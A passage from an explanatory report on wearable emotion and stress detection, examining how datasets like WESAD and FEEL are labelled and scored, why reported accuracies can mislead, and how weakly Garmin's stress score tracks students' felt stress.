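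Other researchers can judge such errors only if a study documents its measurements. Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit*, reviewed 48 studies and examined how five widely used datasets, including WESAD, are documented. Datasets generally state the type of sensor and how often it took readings. They almost never give the electrical resistance between skin and electrode, which shows how good the contact was, and rarely include a measure of signal quality. None of the five datasets mentions checking the sensors against a reference instrument or comparing different devices.

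When studies use different recordings, readers often cannot tell whether a better result comes from a better model or a better sensor, as Bulbul and colleagues conclude. Accuracy also varies widely between studies of one dataset, DREAMER, and differences in how those studies processed and divided the data are the better explanation. Bulbul and colleagues suggest that undocumented differences in electrode contact may help explain the variation, but that seems unlikely because the studies analysed the same recordings.

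The field also depends heavily on one wristband, the Empatica E4. Of the 23 stress datasets that Liu and Ning list from 2018 onwards, 18 include recordings from it. It is uncertain whether results from the E4 apply to other devices.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers train a classifier on examples with reference labels and score it by how well its answers match such labels. No instrument measures feelings directly, so researchers must get the labels another way. Of the 19 datasets that Singh and colleagues compared, ten take their labels from what participants reported, eight from the name of the task or film, and one from expert observers.

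A simple way to label the data is by task, so that everything recorded during a stress test counts as stress. The label is wrong whenever the task fails to produce the intended state. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, one of the six participants rated their stress at 6 out of 10 for the rest session and only 4 for the stress test. The labels still followed the plan of the experiment, so a model that correctly detected this person's stress during the rest session would have been scored as wrong.

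A task meant to induce an emotion can work only weakly, or only some of the time. Schmidt and colleagues tried to amuse participants with eleven funny clips, each followed by five seconds of neutral material. On a nine-point scale, average ratings rose from 6.7 to 7.5 for pleasantness and from 2.5 to 3.0 for arousal. The label "amusement" covers the whole session, including the neutral seconds and any jokes the participant didn't find funny.

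Self-report is the most direct way to detect feelings, because a feeling is a conscious experience that only the person has. But people forget, use rating scales differently and sometimes hide what they feel. They can also be wrong about their emotions, as when someone sincerely denies being angry while slamming cupboard doors.

The timing of ratings causes further errors. In the dataset that Alghoul and colleagues used, participants gave one set of ratings after each video of about five minutes, and the researchers applied those ratings to every one-minute window. If a video is dull for four minutes and terrifying in the last, a participant may well remember the whole video as exciting. Four of the five windows then get the wrong label, even though the participant answered honestly.

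An outside observer can rate someone continuously without interrupting them. *Analysing the Performance of Stress Detection Models on Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices* (2022) describes a driving dataset in which an experimenter sat in the back of the car and moved a slider between 0 and 1 to show how stressed the driver seemed. Researchers later counted everything above 0.4 as stress. Because the experimenter could see the traffic but not what the driver felt, they may have rated a calm driver on a busy road as stressed. Bulbul and colleagues report that a panel rated people's arousal and valence for the AMIGOS dataset from videos of their faces. Raters who rely on faces can mistake a polite smile for pleasure.

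The task name records what the experimenters did, a self-report records what the person noticed and was willing to say, and an observer's rating records how the person appeared. A model trained on one of these may predict the others badly, so it is misleading to call any of them "ground truth", as researchers often do. Schmidt and colleagues took their labels for WESAD from the tasks and used the self-reports only to check that the tasks had worked, yet Bulbul and colleagues describe those self-reports as "objective ground truth".

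Researchers could keep only the moments when several sources agree on the label. The labels would then be more trustworthy, but the test would leave out mild and mixed states, which make up much of ordinary life.

### Stress, speech and effort in WESAD

WESAD shows how hard it is to know what a model has learned, even from a careful experiment. Schmidt and colleagues recruited 12 men and 3 women, mostly in their twenties, from the graduate students at their research centre. The session lasted about two hours.

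| Part | Length | What participants did | Posture | Speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes | Read magazines | About half sat, half stood | No |
| Amusement | 6.5 minutes | Watched funny clips | About half sat, half stood | No |
| Stress | About 10 minutes | Gave a speech, then counted down from 2023 in steps of 17 | About half sat, half stood | Yes |
| Meditation (twice) | 7 minutes each | Followed breathing instructions with eyes closed | All sat | No |

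The stress task is a version of the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory method. Participants had to describe their strengths and weaknesses to three supposed personnel specialists, who were ordinary researchers, and had to count down, starting again after every mistake. Average pleasantness ratings fell from 6.7 to 4.5, and arousal ratings rose from 2.5 to 6.8. However, participants reported more engagement and worry than distress, and their positive affect scores also rose. The label "stress" therefore includes being alert and eager to impress.

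About half the participants stood in each of the three parts that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, so posture is probably not a serious problem in the main comparison. It would be if researchers added meditation as a category, because everyone sat for that. A model could then recognise meditation partly from sitting still and breathing slowly.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether movement alone could identify the task. A model that used only motion data was right about 74% of the time at best, while always answering "not stressed" would have been right 70% of the time. Models that used body signals did much better, so they learned more than movement. But other behaviour can also reveal a task. In *Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (2026), a badge that records activity gave promising results on its own. If a stressful task makes people behave differently,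 such a badge could recognise the task without detecting stress.

Speech is the most serious difficulty. Participants in WESAD spoke during the stress task and were silent in the other parts. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a decision tree on all the signals, its most important feature was variation in the length of the out-breath, ahead of heart rate, and people breathe out irregularly when they talk. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers may have partly learned to tell speaking from silence.

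A wristband without a breathing sensor has the same problem, because speech also affects the heart. In *Speech Detection via Respiratory Inductance Plethysmography, Thoracic Impedance, Accelerometers, and Gyroscopes*, participants' heart rates averaged 81.4 beats per minute when they spoke aloud and 74.2 when they did the same tasks in their heads, even though there was little social pressure. Dodo and Hashimoto (2019), in *Autonomic Nervous System Activity During a Speech Task*, found that 31 students showed more sympathetic activity when they read aloud than when they read silently.

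*Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* calls it "problematic" to compare heart rate variability during the Trier test's silent baseline with variability during its speech, because talking disturbs the rhythm of breathing, which affects the variability. The guidelines recommend comparing the silent baseline with another silent period, such as the minutes in which people prepare the speech, or using a baseline in which people talk without stress.

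Speech probably does not explain all of the rise in heart rate during a stress test. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, a similar stress test raised heart rate by 29 beats per minute, from about 68 to 97, while speaking aloud added about 7 in the speech experiment. Comparing two small groups in different laboratories is risky, but the difference suggests that much of the rise has other causes. One may be mental effort, since counting down in steps of 17 is much harder than reading a magazine. WESAD has no condition in which people concentrate hard without being judged, so researchers cannot use it to separate effort from stress.

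The order of events may also matter. Schmidt and colleagues varied the order of the funny clips and the stress task, but always recorded the baseline first. Skin under a strap can become warmer and damper over time, and a model could use these changes to distinguish the baseline from everything after it.

Testing the model on a new person does not solve these problems. In a leave-one-subject-out test, researchers score the model on someone whose data was left out of training, but in WESAD that person, like the people in the training data, spoke only during the stress task. Later researchers have often kept the same labels. *An Improved Subject-Independent Stress Detection Model Applied to Consumer-grade Wearable Devices* (2022) keeps them so that its results can be compared with earlier ones, but this also carries over any errors in the labels.

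Some evidence suggests that models trained on WESAD learn patterns specific to that dataset. Liu and Ning found that models trained on four other stress datasets did far worse on WESAD than models trained on WESAD itself. The gap could exist because the WESAD-trained models relied partly on speech, but differences in sensors and tasks could also explain it.

A better test would compare a stressful speech with a pleasant one. UBFC-Phys, another dataset in the collection by Singh and colleagues, includes both a job interview and a description of a holiday. If a model trained on WESAD labelled the holiday description as stress, it would probably also label a phone call with a friend as stress.

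## What the reported accuracy figures mean

An emotion-recognition program can be much more accurate on people whose data was used to train it than on new people. Irfan, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing*, trained programs to tell positive emotions (amusement, tenderness and gratitude) from negative ones (sadness, disgust and anger) using only the heart's electrical activity. They tested the programs on both groups, with the same sensors and emotions. One algorithm, Extra Trees, scored 93.27% on people whose data was used in training and 52.80% on new people, barely better than a coin toss. The best combination of algorithms fell from 95.59% to 69.92%.

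### Familiar people, new people and new datasets

Irfan and colleagues cut each recording into ten-second pieces. For the higher score, they trained on three quarters of the pieces from each recording and tested on the rest. Each recording comes from one person during one emotion, so all of its pieces have the same label. A program could therefore score well without learning anything about emotion. It could recognise the recording, perhaps from the shape of the person's heartbeat or the position of the electrodes, and repeat its label.

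The researchers conclude that models work better when tailored to the individual. That may well be true, but this comparison can't establish it. A fair test would train the program on Maria's anger on Monday and test it on her anger on Friday, when she has put the sensor on afresh and is angry about something else. (Studies of brain signals have the same problem.)

| Test data | What is new to the program | What a high score is evidence for |
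|---|---|---|
| Other pieces of the same recordings | Almost nothing | It can recognise recordings it has partly seen |
| A later session with the same people | The occasion | It could work for a wearer who has calibrated it |
| People left out of training | The person | It could work for a new wearer in the same experiment |
| A different dataset | The people, the tasks and often the sensor | It could work elsewhere |

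Leave-one-subject-out tests belong in the third row. They are much stricter than a random split, but they still test the model on the same script and in the same laboratory used for training. The last row is the most relevant to a buyer because a watch has to work in unscripted situations for people the company has never measured.

### Classes, balance and picking a winner

Random guessing is right half the time if there are two equally common classes and a quarter of the time if there are four. So an accuracy of 60% is poor for two classes and quite good for four.

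Accuracy also depends on how common each class is. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) uses a version of WESAD, the laboratory stress dataset described earlier, in which 54% of the data windows come from the baseline, 30% from the stress task and 16% from the funny clips. A program that always answered "baseline" would be right 54% of the time.

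Researchers often report an F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real cases caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a watch detects 8 of 10 stressful moments but raises 20 alarms in total, its precision is 0.40, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 score is about 0.53. A program that never raises an alarm has an F1 score of zero.

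An F1 score can also mislead unless the researchers say which class it is for, or that they averaged over classes. Suppose 80% of moments are stressful and a program labels every moment "stressed". Its precision for stress is 0.80 and its recall is 1.00, so its F1 score for stress is 0.89. Its F1 score for calm is zero, and the average of the two, called macro F1, is only 0.44.

Scores also rise when researchers try many models and report the best. If 16 programs guess at random between two equally common answers on 100 test cases, they should average about 50 correct, but the luckiest will typically get about 59. The usual remedy is to choose the model on separate data and use the test data only once. Irfan and colleagues compared ten models on new people, using the same method of choosing features. The models averaged 61.5% accuracy, and the 69.92% in the abstract is the best model's score.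 Part of that gap reflects real differences between the models, but the best score on a test is usually a little too high.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose a stress-detecting watch has a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that it raises an alert in 85% of stressful moments. Suppose its specificity is also 85%, so it stays silent in 85% of the other moments. If 5% of the wearer's moments are stressful, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is right:

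P(stress | alert) = P(alert | stress) × P(stress) / P(alert)

= (0.85 × 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95)

= 0.0425 / 0.185 ≈ 0.23

If a watch correctly flags 85 of 100 readings from stressful moments and wrongly flags 285 of 1,900 other readings, only about 23% of its alerts are right. In the same proportions, a watch that takes a reading every 15 minutes over a 16-hour day would give the wearer about three correct alerts and nine false ones.

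Accuracy alone does not show whether a stress-detecting device is useful. If 95% of moments are not stressful, a device that never alerts is 95% accurate. It scores higher than a watch with 85% accuracy, even though it never detects stress.

The same watch would look much better in a laboratory, where stress tasks take up a large part of the session:

| Share of moments that are stressful | Alerts that are right | F1 score for stress | Accuracy of a device that never alerts |
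|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.85 | 50% |
| 30% | 71% | 0.77 | 70% |
| 5% | 23% | 0.36 | 95% |

The 5% figure is an assumption, and a student in exam week may be stressed far more often. But for most people on most days, false alerts during the many calm hours will outnumber correct ones unless specificity is very high. At 5%, this watch would need a specificity of about 95.5% for half of its alerts to be correct.

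### The FEEL benchmark

The broadest recent comparison is FEEL, which Singh and colleagues released in April 2026. They took skin conductance and optical pulse signals from 19 datasets and converted every label into high or low arousal and positive or negative valence. They tested 16 "architectures" on each dataset, using skin conductance, pulse or both.

Nine of the 16 models are conventional, such as random forests and neural networks, and the team scored these with leave-one-subject-out tests. The other seven are versions of CLSP, a model pretrained to match body signals with written descriptions of feelings. For CLSP, the team split each dataset's participants evenly into a training group and a test group, then swapped the groups and averaged the scores. One version had no further training, and the others trained on 5%, 25% or 50% of the examples in the training group.

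CLSP gave the best result in 71 of 114 comparisons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because CLSP accounted for seven of the 16 entries and was tested differently from its rivals. FEEL did test every model only on people it had not been trained on, which is better practice than in much of the field.

The best scores vary widely between datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the highest F1 score from any model and any combination of sensors, alongside the score a program would get by always giving the same answer. This second score follows from the label counts in the paper, assuming F1 is calculated for that answer alone.

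| Dataset | Setting | Best arousal F1 | Always "high arousal" | Best valence F1 | Always the same valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Four laboratory tasks | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ForDigitStress | Mock online job interviews | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Dapper | Five days of ordinary life | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| LAUREATE | University classes | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
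| VERBIO | Public speaking | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| UBFC-Phys | Rest, speech and arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| CASE | Video clips | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Dapper's 0.94 for valence looks superb, but 2,694 of its 3,001 segments have the same valence label, and a program that always gave that answer would score 0.95. Across the benchmark, the best arousal score is within 0.05 of the score for always answering "high arousal" in 15 of the 19 datasets. For valence, a constant answer comes equally close in 13. (The constant answer here is the label that the paper's table of counts calls negative. The table seems to have swapped negative and positive in several datasets. In MAUS, for example, the text gives the same difficult tasks high arousal and negative valence, but the counts match only if the two valence columns change places.)

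These comparisons do not prove that the models gave constant answers. Singh and colleagues do not say how they calculated F1. If they averaged it over both classes, a constant answer would never score above 0.5, and many of the results would be good. Such averaging seems unlikely, because it would mean that the best valence score for LAUREATE was slightly worse than the score from always giving the more common answer. The scores also rise and fall with the share of one label, as expected if many of the models mostly gave that label. Without accuracy figures or counts of each type of error, it is unclear whether most of these scores show any ability to recognise arousal or valence.

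For arousal, the best models clearly beat a model that always gives the same answer on WESAD, on ScientISST MOVE and, by smaller margins, on ForDigitStress and CASE. ScientISST MOVE is the least relevant to emotion, because its participants lifted chairs, greeted people, walked, jumped and ran, and the researchers counted running and jumping as high arousal. The best model's score of 0.88 there mostly shows that wristbands can detect exercise. In another dataset, aerobic cycling counts as positive valence at up to 85 revolutions a minute and as negative valence above that.

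The team also tried to sort segments into four classes, each combining high or low arousal with positive or negative valence. The best scores for each combination of sensors ranged from 0.269 on ADARP to 0.987 on WESAD. ADARP, which has data from the daily lives of people with alcohol use disorder, contributed only 17 labelled segments, so its score is almost meaningless. EmoWear, in which 48 people watched video clips, is more informative. Its best F1 scores were 0.67 for arousal and 0.78 for valence, but only 0.293 for the four classes.

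WESAD's 0.987 for arousal and valence together is odd because arousal alone, which should be easier to predict, reached only 0.91 on the same dataset. The labels explain this. The team counted the baseline as low arousal and negative, stress as high and negative, amusement as high and positive, and meditation as low and positive. Each of the four classes is exactly one laboratory task, so a model only has to recognise which task the person is doing to get 0.987. It is also hard to defend counting the baseline, when people read magazines, as unpleasant, although the team cites possible anxiety about what was coming.

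Singh and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets mainly to how strongly the tasks aroused emotion and how good the labels were. Both probably matter. Signal noise explains less than one might expect. The team's artefact detector flagged about 92% of the pulse data in WESAD and none in UBFC-Phys, although both datasets used the same model of wristband. WESAD still had far better pulse-based scores, though the detector may be unreliable.

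### Training on real life and testing in the laboratory

Singh and colleagues also trained models on one group of datasets and tested them on another. Models trained on real-life data scored up to 0.79 for valence and 0.72 for arousal on laboratory data. Models trained on all but one of the real-life datasets and tested on the remaining one scored no higher than 0.49. It would be surprising if data from nurses' shifts and university classes helped a model recognise emotions in a laboratory but not in other real-life settings.

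The researchers attribute the low scores to the great variability of real life, and the four real-life datasets do differ a great deal. One records when hospital nurses felt stressed during the COVID-19 pandemic, and another records how students rated their lectures. In ADARP, the researchers labelled anxiety as high arousal but stress as low arousal, to balance the classes. A model trained on three of these datasets is therefore tested on a rather different task with the fourth.

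Variability can't be the full explanation, because models trained on laboratory data also scored only 0.54 on a laboratory dataset left out of training. The results for gender are even more surprising. For valence, models trained on women scored 0.69 to 0.71 on men, while models trained on men scored only 0.47 to 0.53 on other men. This is probably because the tests within one gender left out a whole dataset, while the tests across genders used data from the same experiments for training and testing. If so, testing on a new experiment lowered scores much more than testing on a new gender.

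The comparison between real life and the laboratory was also uneven because the team tried more models across groups than within them. Within each group, it tried only a random forest and a simple neural network. Across groups, it tried those two, another classical method and all the versions of CLSP, and reported the best result. The 0.79 came from a CLSP model trained on a small amount of real-life data. But CLSP was originally trained on data from 37 people watching virtual-reality videos while connected to laboratory equipment, and it scored 0.67 on laboratory valence before any training on real-life data. Without extra training, it also scored 0.65 for arousal and 0.77 for valence on real-life data, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.49.

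However, a random forest trained on semi-controlled data, such as mock interviews and exercise, reached 0.88 on real-life valence, so the choice of models does not explain everything. Label balance probably matters too. Dapper makes up 70% of the real-life segments, and its more common valence label is the rarer one in the other three real-life datasets. Always predicting that label would score about 0.83 on the four datasets pooled together, but would score poorly on each of the other three individually. If the team pooled segments in one kind of test and averaged over datasets in the other, the same model could score well in the first and poorly in the second.

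The 0.79 is therefore weak evidence that training on real-life data solves the problem of moving between settings, and the 0.49 is equally weak evidence that emotion recognition can't work in real life. A more practical worry is that models trained on Empatica wristbands scored at most 0.62 on data from laboratory devices, so a company can't assume that a model will still work with a different sensor.

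### Is arousal easier to recognise than valence?

Skin conductance follows arousal regardless of valence, so models that use it should predict arousal better than valence. D'Amelio, Galán and colleagues registered this prediction in advance and tested it on published models in *Exploring the Underlying Emotional Models in Emotion Recognition Systems with Electrodermal Activity*. From a review of 99 studies, they found 12 that used skin conductance alone to classify both arousal and valence as high or low, and that reported accuracy.

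These studies supplied 76 pairs of models. Arousal models were more accurate by 3.56 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.30 to 5.47). The team included every reported model rather than only the best ones, which removes one source of inflated scores. But several pairs came from the same study, and the team seems to have treated them as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

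Arousal models are more accurate than valence models, as expected, but the gap is surprisingly small, since one might expect valence models to do no better than chance. D'Amelio and colleagues found that the gap was widest where overall accuracy was low, and suggest that valence models may have performed close to chance there while arousal models did better than chance.

Where accuracy was high, the gap shrank. One explanation is that valence and arousal are often correlated in experiments. If the unpleasant clips in a study are also the most exciting, a program can predict unpleasantness from arousal alone. It would then misclassify delight as distress in ordinary life. Another explanation is that some very accurate models were detecting the recording or the task rather than the emotion. The researchers treat extremely high accuracies as outliers to be interpreted with caution.

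Incomplete reporting makes it hard to choose between these explanations. About half of the 99 studies did not use, or did not name, a questionnaire about participants' feelings, and only 23 interpreted their results in terms of psychology or physiology. The studies date from 2010 to 2020. FEEL does not show a clear advantage for arousal either. Its average best F1 scores on skin conductance were 0.68 for arousal and 0.66 for valence, but the problems with its F1 scores make that comparison unreliable.

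### The 85.6% figure for student stress

*The Performance of Wearable AI in Detecting Stress Among Students* (Abd-alrazaq, Alajlani and colleagues, 2024) reports a pooled accuracy of 0.856. It says that wearables classified students correctly in 85.6% of cases, but this wording makes the figure sound much firmer than it is.

The review covers 19 studies, but only six reported enough data for the pooled estimate. Those six supplied 37 accuracy figures because most had tried several algorithms, and the reviewers took the highest accuracy for each algorithm. The total of 11,425 "participants" therefore counts the same data again for each algorithm. The confidence interval runs from 0.698 to 0.934, and about 99% of the variation between the results comes from something other than sampling error. When results differ this much, their average is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular device.

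Accuracy varied greatly with the source of the labels. It averaged 0.933 when the label was the task, such as an arithmetic test, and 0.706 when it came from students' own reports. Abd-alrazaq and colleagues say this is because objective assessments are more reliable. It seems at least as likely that a task is easier to recognise than a feeling, as the problems with speech and effort in WESAD suggest. For a watch that claims to show felt stress, 0.706 is the more relevant figure.

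Other comparisons in the review are misleading. Studies with three or more stress levels appear more accurate than those with two, at 0.944 against 0.773, although more classes should make the task harder. The same 0.944 appears for electrodes, for devices worn away from the wrist, and for studies that combined heart rate with skin conductance. All four results rest on the same 12 accuracy figures, so the comparisons can't show which factor explains the higher accuracy. The reviewers acknowledge the overlap. They also found higher accuracy in small datasets than in large ones, 0.947 against 0.769, and point out that all the small ones used task labels.

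Only two of the 19 studies used a leave-one-out test. Eleven used k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and tests on each in turn. Unless researchers keep all of a person's data in one part, pieces of the same recording can end up in both the training and test data.

Sensitivity averaged 0.755 across estimates from six studies, and specificity averaged 0.744 across estimates from only two. If both figures held in daily life and 5% of moments were stressful, about 13% of alerts would be correct. The evidence has changed little since. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, which reviews studies of college students from 2020 to 2025, found mostly small, similar groups of participants, frequent use of the WESAD dataset, and simple labels of "stressed" or "not stressed".

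### What personal calibration adds

Simon and Chetouani offer better evidence than Irfan and colleagues that a model can gain from knowing its wearer. In leave-one-subject-out tests on WESAD, their neural network had to distinguish baseline, stress and amusement from wristband data. They then gave the network different kinds of information about the new person:

| What the network had from the new person | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
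|---|---|---|
| No history | 83.99% | 77.07% |
| Their other recordings, without labels | 87.91% | 81.83% |
| About 8 labelled windows | 88.08% | 84.85% |
| About 40 labelled windows | 96.23% | 95.05% |

The second row is the most interesting because the wearer would not have to label anything. A large model pretrained on general time series, but not on body signals, searches the person's recordings for the 16 windows most similar to the current one. The network then uses a summary of those windows to adjust its prediction. A watch in live use would not have later recordings to search, so the researchers also tested a version limited to the person's earlier recordings and other people's data. It still reached 87.27%. With only other people's data, accuracy fell to 78.90%, below the 83.99% of the network with no history. The gain therefore seems to come from the person's own patterns, but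 it is modest, and about 29% of people saw no improvement, averaged over five runs.

The 96.23% figure calls for more caution. Each window lasts 60 seconds and a new one starts every three seconds, so neighbouring windows share 57 seconds of data. Forty labelled windows total 40 minutes, slightly more than the roughly 37 minutes recorded per person. If they were spread across the session, most test windows would overlap with at least one of them. Part of the improvement could then come from the labelled windows containing much of the test data, as in the random split by Irfan and colleagues. Eight labelled windows would overlap much less with the test data, so the 88.08% is a more believable indication of what calibration can do.

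Large pretrained models did not help much on their own. Simon and Chetouani fed the output of three such models to a simple classifier and got accuracies between 76.70% and 81.19%, all lower than that of the smaller network trained directly on WESAD. The pretrained models were useful for finding similar moments in a person's history.

All these gains come from 15 people, each recorded in a single laboratory session, with labels taken from the tasks. To calibrate a watch in the same way, the wearer would have to label moments of stress as well as calm, and those labels would have to stay useful on another day, after bad sleep or in hot weather. Simon and Chetouani did not test whether they would, and could not have done so with WESAD, which has only one session per person.

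## Whether a watch's stress score matches felt stress

A stress-detecting watch may detect a laboratory stress task but still be a poor guide to how its wearer feels in daily life. To check, researchers can give wearers short questionnaires several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment, and compare the answers with the watch's score at the same moments. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) did this for three months with students who wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4. They found almost no connection between the watch's stress score and felt stress.

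### Four questionnaires a day for 85 days

The study is part of a Leiden University project to build an early-warning system for depression. Four times a day for 85 days, students in the Netherlands rated the statements "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Each morning they also rated "Last night, I slept well". The watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, and the team averaged the scores from the half hour around each questionnaire.

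Some people have high scores whatever they feel, and some call themselves stressed more readily than others. The team therefore used a mixed model, which separates changes within one person from differences between people. For student *i* at time *t*, it is:

scoreᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + β₂x̄ᵢ + β₃dᵢₜ + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢ(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + eᵢₜ

Here *x* is the student's answer, *x̄* is that student's average answer, *d* is the time of day and *e* is the error. The *u* terms let each student have their own starting level and their own slope. β₁ is the average change in the score when a student feels one point more stressed than usual. For stress, β₁ was 0.49. If Maria usually answers 2 but answers 5 before an exam, the model predicts that her score will be about 1.5 points higher than usual for that time of day, on a scale of 100.

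The team used the same kind of model to compare tiredness with Garmin's "Body Battery", a score for the body's energy reserves. They also used one, without a term for time of day, to compare sleep quality with the hours of sleep the watch recorded.

| Watch measure | Students analysed | Change per one-point rise in the answer (95% confidence interval) | Standardised effect | Share of students with a reversed association |
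|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress score | 730 | +0.49 points (0.35 to 0.63) | 0.026 | About 35% |
| Body Battery | 781 | −1.55 points (−1.68 to −1.42) | −0.082 | About 17% |
| Hours of sleep | 709 | +0.33 hours, or 20 minutes (0.31 to 0.35) | 0.26 | About 6% |

The last column is calculated from the model. Siepe and colleagues give no percentages and say only that the stress association was negative for a "substantial amount" of students. Their model assumes that the students' slopes follow a normal distribution, which for stress has a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29. About 35% of this distribution is below zero, meaning that these students' scores tended to fall as they felt more stressed. By the same calculation, about 77% of students would see their score rise or fall by less than 10 points between feeling "not at all" and "very much" stressed.

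For the average student, going from one end of the stress scale to the other raised the watch's stress score by about 3 points. The score was about 19 points higher at midday and about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. Without the time of day, the students' answers explained about 0.1% of the variation in the score.

The watch's stress score correlated with felt stress, but far too weakly to be useful to a wearer. The team had enough data to measure this small correlation precisely, though the press often reported it as "no correlation". Students who felt more stressed on average may also have had slightly higher scores, but that result was not statistically significant.

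### How far the result can be trusted

Siepe and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, but the risk that they picked a method for its striking answer is not a serious concern. They repeated the analysis with 15 combinations of time window and delay, and β₁ was always between 0.17 and 0.67. Using the peak score in each window instead of the average helped only slightly.

The sample matters more. About 81% of the students available for the study were women, and their average age was 22.5. The project excluded people with moderate or severe symptoms of depression and several other mental health problems. The average stress rating was only 2.43 out of 7, and a link with felt stress is hard to find in people who seldom report much of it. A sample that included people in real distress might show a stronger association. However, the severity of participants' depressive symptoms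 made no difference to the result.

The typical student's data also lacked a third of the questionnaires and 42% of the stress scores. Some of these scores were missing because the watch does not calculate stress during physical activity.

The study tested only one device, the Garmin Vivosmart 4, which Notebookcheck dates to about 2018 and says Garmin replaced in 2022. The neuroscientist Denise van der Mee told VU Amsterdam (2023) that Fitbit, Garmin and Apple watches all use more or less the same algorithm. If so, the result should apply to other watches. But her claim is hard to check because the companies do not publish their formulas. Fitbit's Sense 2 also measures skin conductance, which the Vivosmart 4 does not.

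The association between the watch's stress score and felt stress was weaker in the two groups of students who took part in summer, and in one of them it was zero. The associations for tiredness and sleep were stronger in these same groups, so the watches did not simply work worse in warm weather. Siepe and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause.

### Excitement, movement and heart rate

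The stress score may follow arousal, which can be pleasant, rather than felt stress. *Are you stressed or just excited?* is a 28-day study of 95 healthy students in the Netherlands, who wore a Garmin device and reported their emotions five times a day. Higher scores were associated with positive emotions of high or moderate intensity, but not with negative emotions. Scores were lower when students felt calmer or more relaxed. The researchers conclude that the name "Stress Score" is "incorrect and misleading to consumers".

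These results do not fit a pure measure of arousal either, because such a measure should rise with fear and anger as well as enthusiasm. The researchers suggest that the score mainly reflects parasympathetic activity, which promotes rest. If so, it shows how far a person is from being relaxed. That would explain the results for calm but not the missing association with negative emotions, which is perhaps because these students were rarely very angry or afraid.

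Another possibility is that people feel enthusiastic when they are active and miserable when they are sitting down. Lutz, Veltmann and two colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Associations between wearables vital parameters and self-perceived mood*. They gave Apple Watches to 53 adolescents, who rated their mood on a ten-point emoji scale up to six times a day for two weeks. Mood was better after an hour with more steps and worse after more time sitting. The study did not test a stress score, but it suggests how light activity could both raise a score and accompany a good mood, even though watches stop scoring during exercise.

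In the same study, the sleep duration recorded by the watch was unrelated to the day's mood, but the adolescents' own ratings of their sleep were related to it. Someone in a good mood may remember their sleep as better than it was, so the link between the two ratings may be weak evidence about sleep itself. The company Smilamind funded the research. According to the paper, the funder had no part in the analysis or writing, but two of the four authors work for Smilamind and helped edit the paper.

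Laboratory studies complement studies of daily life because they can control what the wearer is doing. In the preregistered main study of *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, 60 participants rested and did mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin Vivosmart 4 and a chest strap. Garmin's stress score differed between stress and rest, and it correlated with heart rate and heart rate variability from the strap. But heart rate had the strongest association with how stressed participants said they felt, while the score had only marginal predictive value.

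Garmin's extra processing did not bring its stress score closer to what people felt. The score is calculated mainly from heart rate and its variability, but combining a useful measurement with less useful ones can dilute it. The strap may also have measured the heart more accurately than the watch.

### What goes into the score

The formula comes from the Finnish company Firstbeat. Its white paper, Firstbeat's *Stress and Recovery Analysis Method Based on 24-hour Heart Rate Variability* (2014), describes the general method:

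1. Software corrects false and missed heartbeats and calculates several measures of heart rate variability, including RMSSD.
2. It uses the heartbeats to estimate breathing rate and oxygen consumption.
3. If estimated oxygen consumption exceeds 30% of the person's maximum, it labels that stretch of time "physical activity". It labels lighter activity and recovery from exercise separately.
4. If heart rate is low for that person and variability is high and even, it labels the stretch "recovery".
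5. It labels everything else either "stress" or "unrecognised". A stretch counts as stress if heart rate is raised, variability is below the person's resting level and breathing is slow relative to heart rate.

The software therefore checks for stress only after ruling out exercise and relaxation. A person who is chatting, concentrating or digesting lunch could well be classed as stressed. Firstbeat lists digestion, pregnancy, sauna and excitement as "stress factors", alongside burnout and sorrow.

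The company's own data show how broad the category is. In recordings from about 20,000 people, stress made up 51% of a typical day, or more than 12 hours, with 52% on workdays and 49% on days off. These figures are unremarkable as a measure of bodily activation, but if they measured felt stress, people would be stressed for three quarters of their waking lives and a day off would hardly help.

The white paper does not give all the thresholds or explain how the software weighs the measures, and Siepe and colleagues say that nobody could reproduce the score from it. They found that about 57% of all scores were between 0 and 25, the range Garmin calls "resting", and that scores bunched at exactly 25. They suspect that Garmin may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. Without the full method, outsiders can't rule this out. If they are right, the scores partly reflect a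 decision about what customers would like to see.

### Is the watch wrong, or the wearer?

Suppose Maria's watch shows a stress score of 80 and she says she is not stressed. The watch may have mismeasured her body, or Maria may have misreported her feelings. The score and her report could also both be accurate, if her body is highly activated but she feels fine.

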